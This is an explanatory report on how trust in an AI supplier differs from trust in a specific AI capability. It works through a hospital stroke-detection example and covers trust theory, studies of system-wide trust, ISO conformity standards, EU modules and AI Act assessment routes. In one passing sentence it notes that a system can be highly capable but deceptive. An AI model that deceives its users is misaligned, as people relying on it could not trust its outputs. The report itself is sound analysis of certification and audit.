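# Trusting an Actor and Trusting a Specific AI Capability: How Certification, Audit and Assurance Treat the Difference

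## What it means to trust an actor and to trust a capability

People who rely on artificial intelligence (AI) can trust an actor or a capability. An actor is a party that makes choices and can keep or break commitments, such as the company that develops an AI system, the firm that sells it or the laboratory that tests it. A capability is what a given version of an AI system can do on a stated task under stated conditions. Auditors, certifiers and testing laboratories gather evidence on both. Buyers, regulators and the public often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other. Much of certification and audit involves keeping the two kinds of evidence separate, or finding a defensible way to draw conclusions about one from evidence about the other.

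Suppose a company offers stroke-detection software to a hospital. The software analyses each brain scan as it leaves the scanner and, if it finds signs of a stroke, moves the patient to the top of the radiologist's list. Brain tissue dies quickly without blood, so an early flag can prevent lasting disability. The software does harm when it misses a stroke, particularly if staff have come to assume that a scan without a flag can wait.

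To trust the supplier, the hospital needs to know whether the company reports faults promptly, tells customers when it changes the software, and looks after the scans it receives. Records of past faults, references from other customers and an inspection of the company's procedures help answer this. The hospital also needs to know whether this version of the software detects strokes in its own patients, on its own scanners. To find out, it could run the software on a year of old scans and compare the flags with the diagnoses that doctors eventually confirmed.

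A company can deserve trust when its software does not, and the reverse. A scrupulous company may have trained its software on scans from large city hospitals with new machines, and the software may miss strokes in an older, rural population. A hospital that looks only at the supplier will overlook this problem. A careless company may have licensed an excellent model from someone else. A hospital that looks only at the software will then get good results until an update makes them worse, and the company may not mention the update.

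### A trusts B to do X

Philosophers often describe trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In everyday speech, we tend to leave out the X. We say we trust a colleague, though we may trust her to cover a shift but not to keep a secret.

Trust in an actor leaves X broad. A hospital that trusts the company expects it to behave decently in many situations, such as a security flaw, a takeover or a dispute over who pays for a recall, and in some that nobody has thought of yet. This breadth is useful because no purchase agreement lists every way a supplier could let a customer down. When the hospital trusts a capability instead, X is specific. It might expect the software to flag at least 95 in every 100 blockages of a main brain artery in adults, on scans from the hospital's two machines. B also changes from the company to one version of one product.

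A tester can check a fixed X, but the result applies only to that X. Figures for adults are a poor guide to children, and figures for version 4 may be a poor guide to version 5.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, argue that the question "Do people trust AI?" should be rewritten as "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a survey of 48,340 people around the world, of whom almost half were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. This suggests that people's trust varies with the use, at least when a questionnaire asks about different uses. But "AI in healthcare" is still a very broad category, which includes both software that detects strokes and software that books appointments.

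### Reliance and trustworthiness

Trusting someone or something means accepting vulnerability to them in the expectation that they will do a particular thing. Relying on something means only acting on the expectation that it will work, without attributing commitments or goodwill to it. The philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* started much of the modern discussion, gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his regular habits. If Kant had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

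On this view the hospital trusts the company and relies on the software. When the software misses a stroke, the staff lose something they counted on, but if the company knew about the weakness and kept quiet, it has also wronged them. Everett and colleagues report that many philosophers hold strictly to this division and regard "trust in AI" as a conceptual mistake. But in one preprint that the review cites, ordinary speakers found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". Whether an AI system can itself be an actor is still disputed. "Trust in a capability" is a loose phrase, which in the hospital's case means relying on the software while accepting the harm that a miss would cause.

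A person or system is trustworthy if trust in them would be well placed, whether or not anyone trusts them. People judge machines from limited cues, as they do each other, so a system can deserve trust and not receive it, or the reverse. For example, radiologists may distrust a detector even after engineers have made it accurate.

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, sets three conditions for a system to be trustworthy. The first two are that, when used correctly, it dependably does well what its makers intended and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The third is that the people who are meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. Medical imaging shows why the third condition matters. Tate describes AI systems that helped physicians identify cancers in controlled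 experiments but, in clinical practice, raised costs without improving detection, and some patients fared worse. The suggested explanation is that physicians behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The "stated conditions" of the stroke detector's capability therefore have to include the radiologists, their workload and what they do with unflagged scans.

### Grounds for trusting

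The most influential account of why one party trusts another comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, names three grounds for trust. Ability is the skill to do what the truster needs, and the paper stresses that it is specific to a domain. Someone may be excellent at technical work but poor at dealing with customers. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

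John Lee and Katrina See adapted this scheme to machines in *Trust in Automation* (2004). Their grounds for trust are performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it does it and whether that method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use). These grounds correspond roughly to those in the original scheme, and each can be applied to the supplier or to the software.

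| Ground | For the supplier | For this version of the stroke detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ability / performance | Experience with medical software, skilled staff, results of earlier products | Share of strokes it flags, and of healthy scans it flags by mistake, in local patients |
| Integrity / process | Whether the company follows its own procedures and reports faults | Whether it picks up signs of stroke, or some accidental feature of the scans |
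| Benevolence / purpose | Whether the company would put patients' interests ahead of a sale | Whether the developer built it for sorting a queue or for making a diagnosis |

Benevolence and integrity are grounds for trusting an actor. Purpose also concerns an actor, because the intention belongs to the designers. Capability is in the top right-hand cell, the one where measurement can settle whether trust is warranted. Process is hard to classify because "how it works" may refer to the company's procedures or to the model's workings, and good procedures do not guarantee a sound model.

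The top row is also a problem, because researchers who study trust in companies use "ability" to cover the company's skill, the quality of its training data and the reliability of its products. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) uses such a scheme, drawn from interviews with industry decision-makers. The grouping is reasonable for studying what moves public opinion of a company, but it means that "this is an able company" and "this product works" can be mistaken for the same claim.

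How much performance and morality each matter to trust depends on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A system can also be strong on one and weak on the other, for instance highly capable but deceptive.

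Lee and See came close to the distinction between actor and capability when they separated three ways in which trust can match, or fail to match, what a machine can do. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability overall. Resolution is how finely trust varies as capability varies. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A radiologist whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the detector on blocked arteries and doubts it on small bleeds, whereas one whose trust has low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole product. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it changes when the software's performance changes, say after an update or when the hospital replaces a scanner.

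*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) treats Lee and See's paper as the first conceptual model of how trust comes to match a machine's capability. Lee and See wrote about people and automated systems and said little about the company behind the system. Still, trusting software because one trusts its supplier looks like the least specific end of the same scale, where a single opinion covers every product, version and use.

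### Trust as belief in a contract

The computer science paper *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) builds its account on work by the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, for whom trusting someone involves believing that they will stick to a commitment. In the AI version, a human H trusts a model M to a contract C if H perceives M as capable of keeping C and accepts vulnerability to what M does. The contract can be any stated expectation of the system's behaviour, such as that it will be accurate, treat men and women alike, or protect private data. If H uses M but sees no risk in doing so, the account does not count this as trust.

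C should be stated because "trust that the model is correct" turns out to mean trust that one can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than a coin toss. Suppose an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another. Its overall score has not changed, but a user now knows which answers to accept. Similarly, a hospital can use a stroke detector with a known blind spot more safely than one that is slightly more accurate on average but has no known pattern of failure.

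Contracts also depend on context. A medical model may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with features that were rare there, even though the expectation is worded the same way for both. On this account, broad trust in a system is a bundle of contracts, each needing its own method of evaluation, and "trustworthy AI" covers a very large number of them.

Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. Their account therefore involves the actor, although it begins as an analysis of trust in a model. Only the company can have an obligation to the hospital to make the software meet the 95 in 100.

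They also propose a test for whether trust is warranted, which is whether the system's trustworthiness causes it. More exactly, H's trust in M to keep C is warranted if changing M's capacity to keep C would change H's trust. For example, a user might believe a model's predictions because it has an attractive interface. Attractive interfaces and good models often go together, since a large budget pays for both. But if someone secretly made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, this user's trust would not change. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent and trusting it does no harm for now.

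The definition leads to an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a model, make the model worse or better without changing anything else, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of the trust was warranted.

A supplier's reputation can create trust in the same way as the interface. If the hospital's staff trust the stroke detector because of who makes it, they would at first put just as much trust in a version that missed twice as many strokes. Unlike the interface, a supplier's reputation depends partly on how well its detectors work, so a bad version would damage that reputation. But this would take time, and more strokes would be missed among the patients scanned in the meantime.

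Better evidence can be an expert's opinion, data from actual use, or a test set, which is a collection of cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "extrinsic" when it comes from watching what a system does rather than following how it reasons, and they describe it as trust in the evaluation scheme. Each of these schemes has a weakness. Relying on an expert means judging a person, which is again trust in an actor. Data from use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases turn up, and the true answer may be missing. A test set supports a conclusion about the hospital's patients only if its labels are right, its cases resemble those patients and continue to do so, and its scoring measures what the hospital wants. For example, a detector may score well by finding large, obvious strokes that the radiologists did not need help with.

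### How well people separate the parts of a system

Experiments on people who work with several automated aids at once suggest that they often do not keep their trust specific to each aid. If they did, the difference between trusting an actor and trusting a capability would be largely a matter of definition.

Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, in which a person judges each automated aid on its own record, from system-wide trust, in which the record of one aid affects the person's judgement of the others. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants carried out a tracking task that simulated flying an unmanned aircraft while watching two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants appeared to combine their experience of both aids into a single rating of the whole system instead of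 rating each aid separately.

With only two gauges, the less reliable one makes up half of the system. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) therefore used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. It also gave participants information and feedback about the aids. This improved performance overall, but the rate at which participants agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern, in which a weak aid lowered agreement with the others even when participants had been told which one was weak.

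The effect has turned up in other settings. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with eight gauges, in which a single aid that was 70% reliable lowered trust in the rest, and false alarms lowered trust more than misses did. In the paper's own first study, 94 people imagined a flight, and some were told that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people also gave lower trust ratings to the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and even the video screen in the seat. In a second survey of 120 people, a faulty fuel warning light in a rental car had the same effect on trust in unrelated equipment such as the antilock brakes. The only predictor of who would generalise was how negatively people said they feel when automated devices fail. Age, income, education and experience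 of automation did not predict it.

Participants in these surveys may have been more reasonable than those in the gauge experiments. In the laboratory, the experimenters set each aid's reliability independently, so a participant who trusts a perfect aid less because another aid is faulty is wrong. But one airline maintains both the masks and the flaps on an aircraft, so a passenger who hears of a fault in one may learn a little about how the airline maintains the other. Whether that inference is sound depends on how much the parts have in common, and a story of a few lines doesn't include enough detail to tell.

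Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, tested whether a change of presentation could keep judgements apart. In a simulated smart home, 82 students set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of them dealt with one voice for the whole house. The others had a different voice and name for each room. The lighting worked perfectly for 12 rounds. Then, for 48 rounds, the control in the living room worked only 60% of the time while the other three stayed perfect. Participants rated their trust in each room's control from 0 to 100 after each phase, with these average results:

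| Lighting control | One voice, before and after | Four voices, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (fell to 60% reliable) | 47.2, then 20.9 | 44.7, then 23.8 |
| Bedroom (stayed at 100%) | 45.2, then 67.8 | 46.1, then 41.9 |
| Kitchen (stayed at 100%) | 46.5, then 64.5 | 45.2, then 42.8 |
| Dining room (stayed at 100%) | 45.7, then 63.3 | 43.9, then 41.2 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust changed for every room and rose for the reliable ones. The good components seemed to look better next to a bad one, whereas in the gauge studies a bad component had lowered trust in the good ones. Lopez and colleagues interpreted the result as system-wide trust in the one-voice group and component-specific trust in the four-voice group.

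It is a problem to treat the four-voice result as the success, because the three good rooms really were perfect and by the end participants had had 48 more rounds in which to notice. Over those rounds the one-voice group's ratings moved towards the truth, while the four-voice group's stayed in the low forties. The paper considers this interpretation but argues for its own, because ratings of the good rooms changed when only the living room had. Under either interpretation, people can judge each part separately and still judge it badly.

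The number of voices also had no significant effect on what participants did. Taken together, the two groups used the living-room assistant less after the change and the others more. Average use differed between the groups in the same direction as the trust ratings, with the one-voice group delegating the bedroom lights in 35% of rounds before the change and 51% after, but the difference between the groups could have been chance.

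In some older studies, people did distinguish between the parts of a system. Lopez and colleagues recount experiments from the early 1990s in which operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. When one became faulty, operators trusted it less but kept their trust in the others. They had worked with the plant over several days, while most participants in later studies had less than an hour, often under time pressure and with a second task. Making the aids look different does not seem to be enough. In another experiment, participants still responded to four drones as one system, even though the drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. Hospital radiologists have long experience with their tools, like the pasteurisation operators, but work under time pressure, like many of the later participants, and it's unclear which would affect their trust more.

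### From components to suppliers

All of these experiments compare parts of one system, so they bear on suppliers and products only by analogy. People may reason about a company's character in ways they do not reason about a gauge.

The nearest direct test is a small study by Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*. Forty-two students did a practice job interview and later saw ratings of their answers for conciseness and anxiety. They believed an AI system had produced the ratings, but trained researchers had rated everyone's answers by hand in the same way. Half of the students read that a graduate student had built the model, using a simple algorithm and 150 interview transcripts. The rest read that it came from Meta AI and used a modern neural network trained on 63 million news articles.

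Students in the Meta group gave themselves ratings closer to the system's. They were also more likely to shift an earlier rating toward the system's, and more willing to apply its advice in future interviews. The groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about trust. A modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 42, but the pattern is plausible, since people's stated trust often doesn't match their behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a 1994 study that found the reverse, where information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but barely affected their willingness to take its advice.

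The more serious limitation is that the description changed several things at once. The students may have responded to the name Meta, the neural network, the size of the dataset, or the label "Basic" or "Advanced". The experiment does show that people follow identical output more closely when it is said to have a more impressive origin, but not how much of that effect is due to the supplier. An experiment that changed only the company's name would settle that.

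Prissé and colleagues had 600 people in Singapore grade imaginary AI companies, each described by five attributes. A company at the lowest level on all five scored about 2.9 in their model. Full explanations of how its technology works added 1.82 points, attention to society's interests and customers' feedback added 1.52, and technology that performs well in a wide variety of complex environments added 0.14. The researchers suppose that participants took adequate performance for granted. Participants were grading companies, so the study does not show that people ignore performance when they choose a product. It does suggest that openness improves a company's standing much more than a good product does.

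People use information about an AI system's performance when they are given it. In a study of 3,000 US adults, summarised by NEJM Clinician, participants imagined that an AI system had diagnosed their rash and chose between two versions of the visit. The versions differed in how the AI performed relative to clinicians, whether respected organisations had vetted it, whether a clinician was present and what data it had been trained on. According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, accuracy outweighed both regulatory approval and certification. The study did not vary the supplier. Patients seldom see such performance information outside an experiment, and without it they have to rely on something else.

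People often trust an AI product because of the name behind it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that among people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it, 54% placed it among their three most trusted AI assistants. The equivalent figure for Google's Gemini was 60%. Since these respondents had not used the product in question, the paper's suggestion that they relied on the OpenAI and Google brands seems fair. Anthropic's Claude was less well known, so trust in it had to come from use.

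Survey researchers can measure trust in an actor and trust in a capability separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has one set of questions on AI companies, including whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits and whether they can control all versions of what they build. Another set covers trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, the question about profits concerns the company's benevolence, and the question about control concerns the company's ability.

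A hospital with no test results can still reasonably start with the supplier's record, which is evidence about its next product. But it would be a mistake to use that record in place of a test the hospital could have run, or to keep trusting the supplier because of its reputation after the scans have shown that the trust was misplaced.

### Assurance, audit, certification and accreditation

Few hospitals can inspect a software company or run a large clinical trial, so they depend on other people's examinations. Four terms recur.

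Assurance means giving others evidence that justifies confidence in a stated claim. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the claim holds.

Different audiences need different arguments. A regulator wants to know that the stroke detector complies with the law, a buyer wants to know that it is safe and worth the price, and the company wants to know that it can bear the liability. Tate recalls that when American Airlines returned the redesigned Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Passengers may well have been reassured that the people in charge believed in the aircraft, but this was of no use to a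 regulator, who needed evidence about the aircraft itself.

An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation or system against stated criteria. An auditor might check whether the stroke-software company's staff handled each fault report as company procedure requires. An audit can also examine the detector itself, so a buyer who hears that "the AI has passed an audit" should ask what the auditor examined.

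Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets a standard. It may cover a company's way of working, a product, or something else, and the standard may be demanding or lenient.

Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor (an auditor, certifier, testing laboratory or evaluator) is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. It covers the assessor rather than the product or organization being assessed. A laboratory may be accredited to test the electrical safety of medical equipment but not to measure how well software detects strokes.

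## What a certificate can be about

Every certificate has an object, the thing the certifier examined. Professionals call such examinations conformity assessment, and they distinguish trust in an actor from trust in a capability mainly by naming the object.

*Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), the common framework for EU product law, defines conformity assessment as showing whether "a product, process, service, system, person or body" meets specified requirements. The stroke detector is a product. The company's way of working is a system, because certifiers use "system" to mean a management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. AI engineers use the same word for the software. A supplier that advertises a "certified AI management system" is describing its own organisation, but a hurried buyer could easily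 think the phrase refers to the detector.

Buyers also need to know the requirements and the method. A draft of ISO/IEC 17067, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a conformity assessment scheme as rules and procedures that cover the object, the requirements and the method. Two certificates for the same stroke detection software could involve different requirements and methods. One certifier may have checked that the software exchanges images correctly with the hospital's archive, and another that it finds blocked arteries.

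### The ISO/IEC 17000 family

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a family of standards for assessors, numbered from 17000. Neither organisation certifies companies against them. ISO's *Conformity assessment* directs anyone who wants a certificate to an outside certification body, so "ISO-certified" means that another organisation has examined something against an ISO standard. PJLabs' *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a presentation for laboratories and certifiers, matches most of the standards below to the activities they cover.

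| Standard for the assessor | What the assessor examines | What the resulting document supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A management system | The organisation has procedures that meet a named standard, and follows them | Whether any given product works |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | A product, process or service | The named object meets the listed requirements | Other versions, other uses and other requirements |
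| ISO/IEC 17025 | Items sent to a laboratory | These items gave these results by this method | Whether other items would give the same results |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | A person | The person has shown a stated competence | The quality of any particular job, and of the person's employer |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | A claim | The claim is true, or is plausible if it concerns the future | Anything the company did not claim |

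A laboratory's test report is the narrowest of these documents. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory must state that its results relate only to the items it tested. If the customer wants a pass or fail, PJLabs notes, the laboratory must use a decision rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory runs the stroke detector on 200 scans that show a blocked main artery, and the software flags 191 of them, or 95.5%. The hospital asked for 95%, but with only 200 scans the true rate could plausibly be from about 92% to 98%. One laboratory might correctly report a pass, while another with a stricter rule might correctly decline to.

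ISO/IEC 17029 is less familiar but suits AI suppliers, who make many claims. An assessor can verify a claim about the past, such as "version 4 flagged 191 of 200 blocked arteries in our trial". If the claim is about intended future use, such as "version 4 is suitable for sorting scans in rural hospitals", the assessor validates it by judging whether the evidence makes it plausible. The wording of the claim limits the work in both cases, so an assessor has no reason to look at children if the supplier made no claim about them.

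ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits presenting a management-system certificate as approval of a product. The certifier must not let the company put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that people could take to mean that the product conforms. The mark may not go on laboratory test reports either. The company may state on the packaging that its management system is certified, if the statement names the company, the standard and the certifier and does not imply that the product is certified. The stroke-software company could therefore write on its website that a named certifier has certified its management system to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. It could not put the mark on the detector's login screen, and "ISO 42001-certified stroke detection" would be misleading even without the mark.

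The standard an assessor works under is only a first clue to what the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to processes and services as well as products, so a certificate issued under it may concern the way a company writes software. What is covered can also vary when there is no outside assessor. ISO (2004), the standard on suppliers' declarations, allows a supplier to declare the conformity of a product, a process, a management system, a person or a body.

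### The EU's modules, from A to H

EU product law relies heavily on suppliers' declarations. A manufacturer declares that its product meets the legal requirements and puts the CE mark on it. The amount of outside examination required beforehand varies. The examiner is usually a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. The 2008 Decision sets out procedures, called modules, from which lawmakers choose when they write rules for toys, lifts or pressure vessels. The modules are lettered A to H, and there are sixteen in total, including variants such as A1 and H1.

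| Module | Short title | What an outside assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| A | Internal production control | Nothing (variants A1 and A2 add product checks) |
| B | Type examination | The design, often with a specimen of the product |
| C | Conformity to type, internal control | Nothing further (C1 and C2 add product checks) |
| D | Production quality assurance | The maker's system for production, inspection and testing |
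| E | Product quality assurance | The maker's system for final inspection and testing |
| F | Product verification | Every unit, or a statistical sample |
| G | Unit verification | One individual product, including its design |
| H | Full quality assurance | The maker's system for design, production, inspection and testing |

Under Module A, the public has only the maker's own declaration and the technical file that supports it. Under Module B, a notified body examines the design and certifies the "type", but a good specimen does not guarantee that the factory will keep making products that match it. Module B must therefore be combined with another module that covers production, according to a summary by MATRADE, Malaysia's trade promotion agency. A maker of gas boilers might combine B with F, so that the notified body first examines a specimen and then checks the boilers that leave the factory.

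Under Module H, the notified body assesses the company more than its products. *Module H*, on nlfnorm.cz, a website about EU product rules, requires the manufacturer to operate an approved quality system covering everything from design to final testing, under the notified body's surveillance. The manufacturer then declares, on its sole responsibility, that its products conform. Its application includes the technical documentation for one model in each category of products, which the auditors use to judge whether the company can identify the requirements that apply and carry out the right tests. They treat this documentation as a sample of the company's work, and the other models in the category go on sale without an outside examination. Under the variant described in the same site's *Module H1*, the notified body must also review the technical design of the products.

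The letters run roughly from trusting the maker's word, through examining products, to approving the maker, but they are not a scale of strictness. The Decision advises lawmakers that manufacturers need a choice between quality-assurance and product-certification modules where an outside assessor is compulsory. EU law thus often accepts evidence about either the actor or the product for the same mark.

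When a notified body takes part in the production stage, its identification number appears beside the CE mark, but a buyer cannot tell from the mark whether the body tested every unit or approved the maker's quality system. To find out, the buyer has to read the declaration of conformity or the certificate behind it.

The more reliably good processes lead to good products, the better the quality system works as a substitute, but there is little direct evidence of how reliable that link is for AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) discusses the distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the AI system's properties and capabilities. The researchers designed a procedure that covers both and tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm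 and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency. They treat process and outcomes as complementary but incomplete signals of quality. They rely on the widely accepted premise that good processes cause good outcomes and did not try to prove it, which they think would take long studies in several fields. Module H depends on the same premise, which has more evidence behind it in industries where manufacturers have decades of records linking procedures to defects.

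Some of the modules also suit software poorly. Modules D, E and F guard against differences between units, such as a poorly soldered board. Copies of a program do not differ in that way, although versions do. For the stroke detector, a type examination would give the hospital better evidence about version 4, while an approved quality system would give it more reason to expect version 5 to be sound.

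### The AI Act's routes

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, similarly sets two groups of obligations for high-risk AI. One group, in Articles 8 to 15, mostly concerns the AI system, including its data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The other concerns the provider, the company that places the system on the market, and includes the duty in Article 17 to run a quality management system.

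Two annexes describe how to check compliance with these obligations. Both cover the actor and the product, but they differ in who does the checking. Under Annex VI (internal control), the provider checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and post-sale monitoring match the documentation. This closely resembles Module A. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and separately examines the AI system's technical documentation, which is similar to Module H1. The notified body can ask for more tests and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model.

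The European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) sets the rules for which systems take which route. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended those rules and postponed the high-risk requirements.

| High-risk AI system | Route | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote identification | Annex VI or VII if the provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications in full, otherwise Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
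| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the uses in Annex III therefore need no outside assessor. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can carry out the assessment itself and declare conformity. An employer that hears the software "has passed its EU conformity assessment" should understand that the seller did the assessment.

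The stroke detector takes the medical-device route. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, a notified body that handles a medium-risk device generally audits the company's quality system and examines the technical documentation of representative devices from its range. If the company sells several similar imaging tools, the stroke detector may not be in the sample. The AI Act's original Article 43(3) applied only the parts of Annex VII that deal with technical documentation. The EU's Digital Omnibus has now added an assessment of the quality management system, so this route includes more evidence about the company than before. The Omnibus's preamble describes the addition as a technical correction.

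A company may still be able to sell a detector without any AI Act assessment after August 2028 if it lawfully placed a unit of the same type and model on the market before then. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly.

Lawmakers postponed the requirements mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Under the Act, regulators presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

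By October 2026 the only harmonised standard was EN 18286, which concerns the actor. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality-management standard for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Other standards were still in development, so a provider could earn a presumption of conformity for its quality management but not for its system's accuracy or robustness. A maker of biometric systems can use internal control only if it has applied standards for the system itself, so it will need Annex VII until those standards exist or the Commission issues common specifications.

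A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully align with the Act.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus temporarily allows notified bodies that already hold a designation under a product law to assess AI in the products that law covers, provided that the authorities have already checked their independence and competence against certain criteria in the AI Act. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for such products begin. That designation will also have a scope, expressed in codes for the product law and the kind of AI. An assessor of the stroke detector would need the code for medical devices and might also need the one for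 AI that processes images and video. A body with experience only of AI that processes text would be a poor choice to assess it.

### A supplier's process and a component in IEC 62443

The IEC 62443 standards for the security of industrial control systems cover the supplier and the component in separate parts. Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops its products, including how it identifies threats, tests its code and handles vulnerability reports. Part 4-2 covers the security functions of a component, such as a controller or a software application, including how it identifies users and protects its communications. Assessors grade the supplier's process by maturity and the component by security level, from 1, for protection against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

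A supplier can hold a certificate to part 4-1 without having a single certified component. But a component can be certified to part 4-2 only if its supplier developed it under a process that meets part 4-1. This requirement makes sense for security because a laboratory can test whether a login function works, but no test can rule out flaws that nobody has thought of. The developer's habits are some evidence of whether such flaws exist and whether the developer will patch them when they are found.

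### Two certificates for the stroke detector

Suppose the stroke-software company sends the hospital two certificates. Both are invented, but their contents follow the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 17065. The most important part of each is the scope statement, which identifies the sites, activities, products or versions that the certificate covers. The first certificate is about the supplier.

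| Line on the certificate | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Organisation: the company, at its Dublin office | Covers this company at this site. If a sister company in another country trains the model, its work is outside the certificate. |
| Standard: ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | A standard for managing AI. It sets no minimum rate for detecting strokes. |
| Scope: design, development and support of AI software for medical imaging | Includes the people who build the detector. "Sales and support" would have left them out. |
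| Issued 1 March 2026, expires 28 February 2029 | The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate in between, so the hospital should confirm its status with the certifier. |
| Certifier's name, with an accreditation mark | Another organisation has examined the certifier. The hospital can check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. |

The first certificate does not name the detector. The hospital can conclude that the detector's team works under procedures that an outsider has examined. It can also ask to see what those procedures produced, such as the record of the last software change. The second certificate concerns the product.

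| Line on the certificate | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Product: stroke detector, version 4.2 | Covers this version. The hospital should compare the number with the one on its own installation. |
| Requirement: flags at least 95% of main-artery blockages and no more than 10% of healthy scans | This is the capability. Small bleeds are not part of it. |
| Intended use: sorting CT scans of adults for review by a radiologist | Excludes children, and excludes use without a radiologist. |
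| Conditions: scanner models A and B | If the hospital's second scanner is a model C, it has no certified result for that machine. |
| Evidence: laboratory report on 2,400 scans from four city hospitals | The hospital should ask how far those patients resemble its own. |
| Holder: the company | Identifies who may use the certificate. The certifier has not necessarily examined how the company handles complaints or security flaws. |

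The scope of a supplier's certificate can be too broad to be of much use. If it says only "AI solutions", the buyer has to guess which teams the auditors visited. A product certificate can have a more precise scope, but a precise scope goes out of date quickly. If the company releases version 4.3 a month after the hospital signs the contract, the product certificate doesn't cover the new version. The supplier's certificate is still valid, and it gives the hospital some reason to expect that the company tested the update before release. The hospital should ask for those test results and, before switching over, run version 4.3 on the past scans it used to check version 4.2.

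## Certifying an organisation

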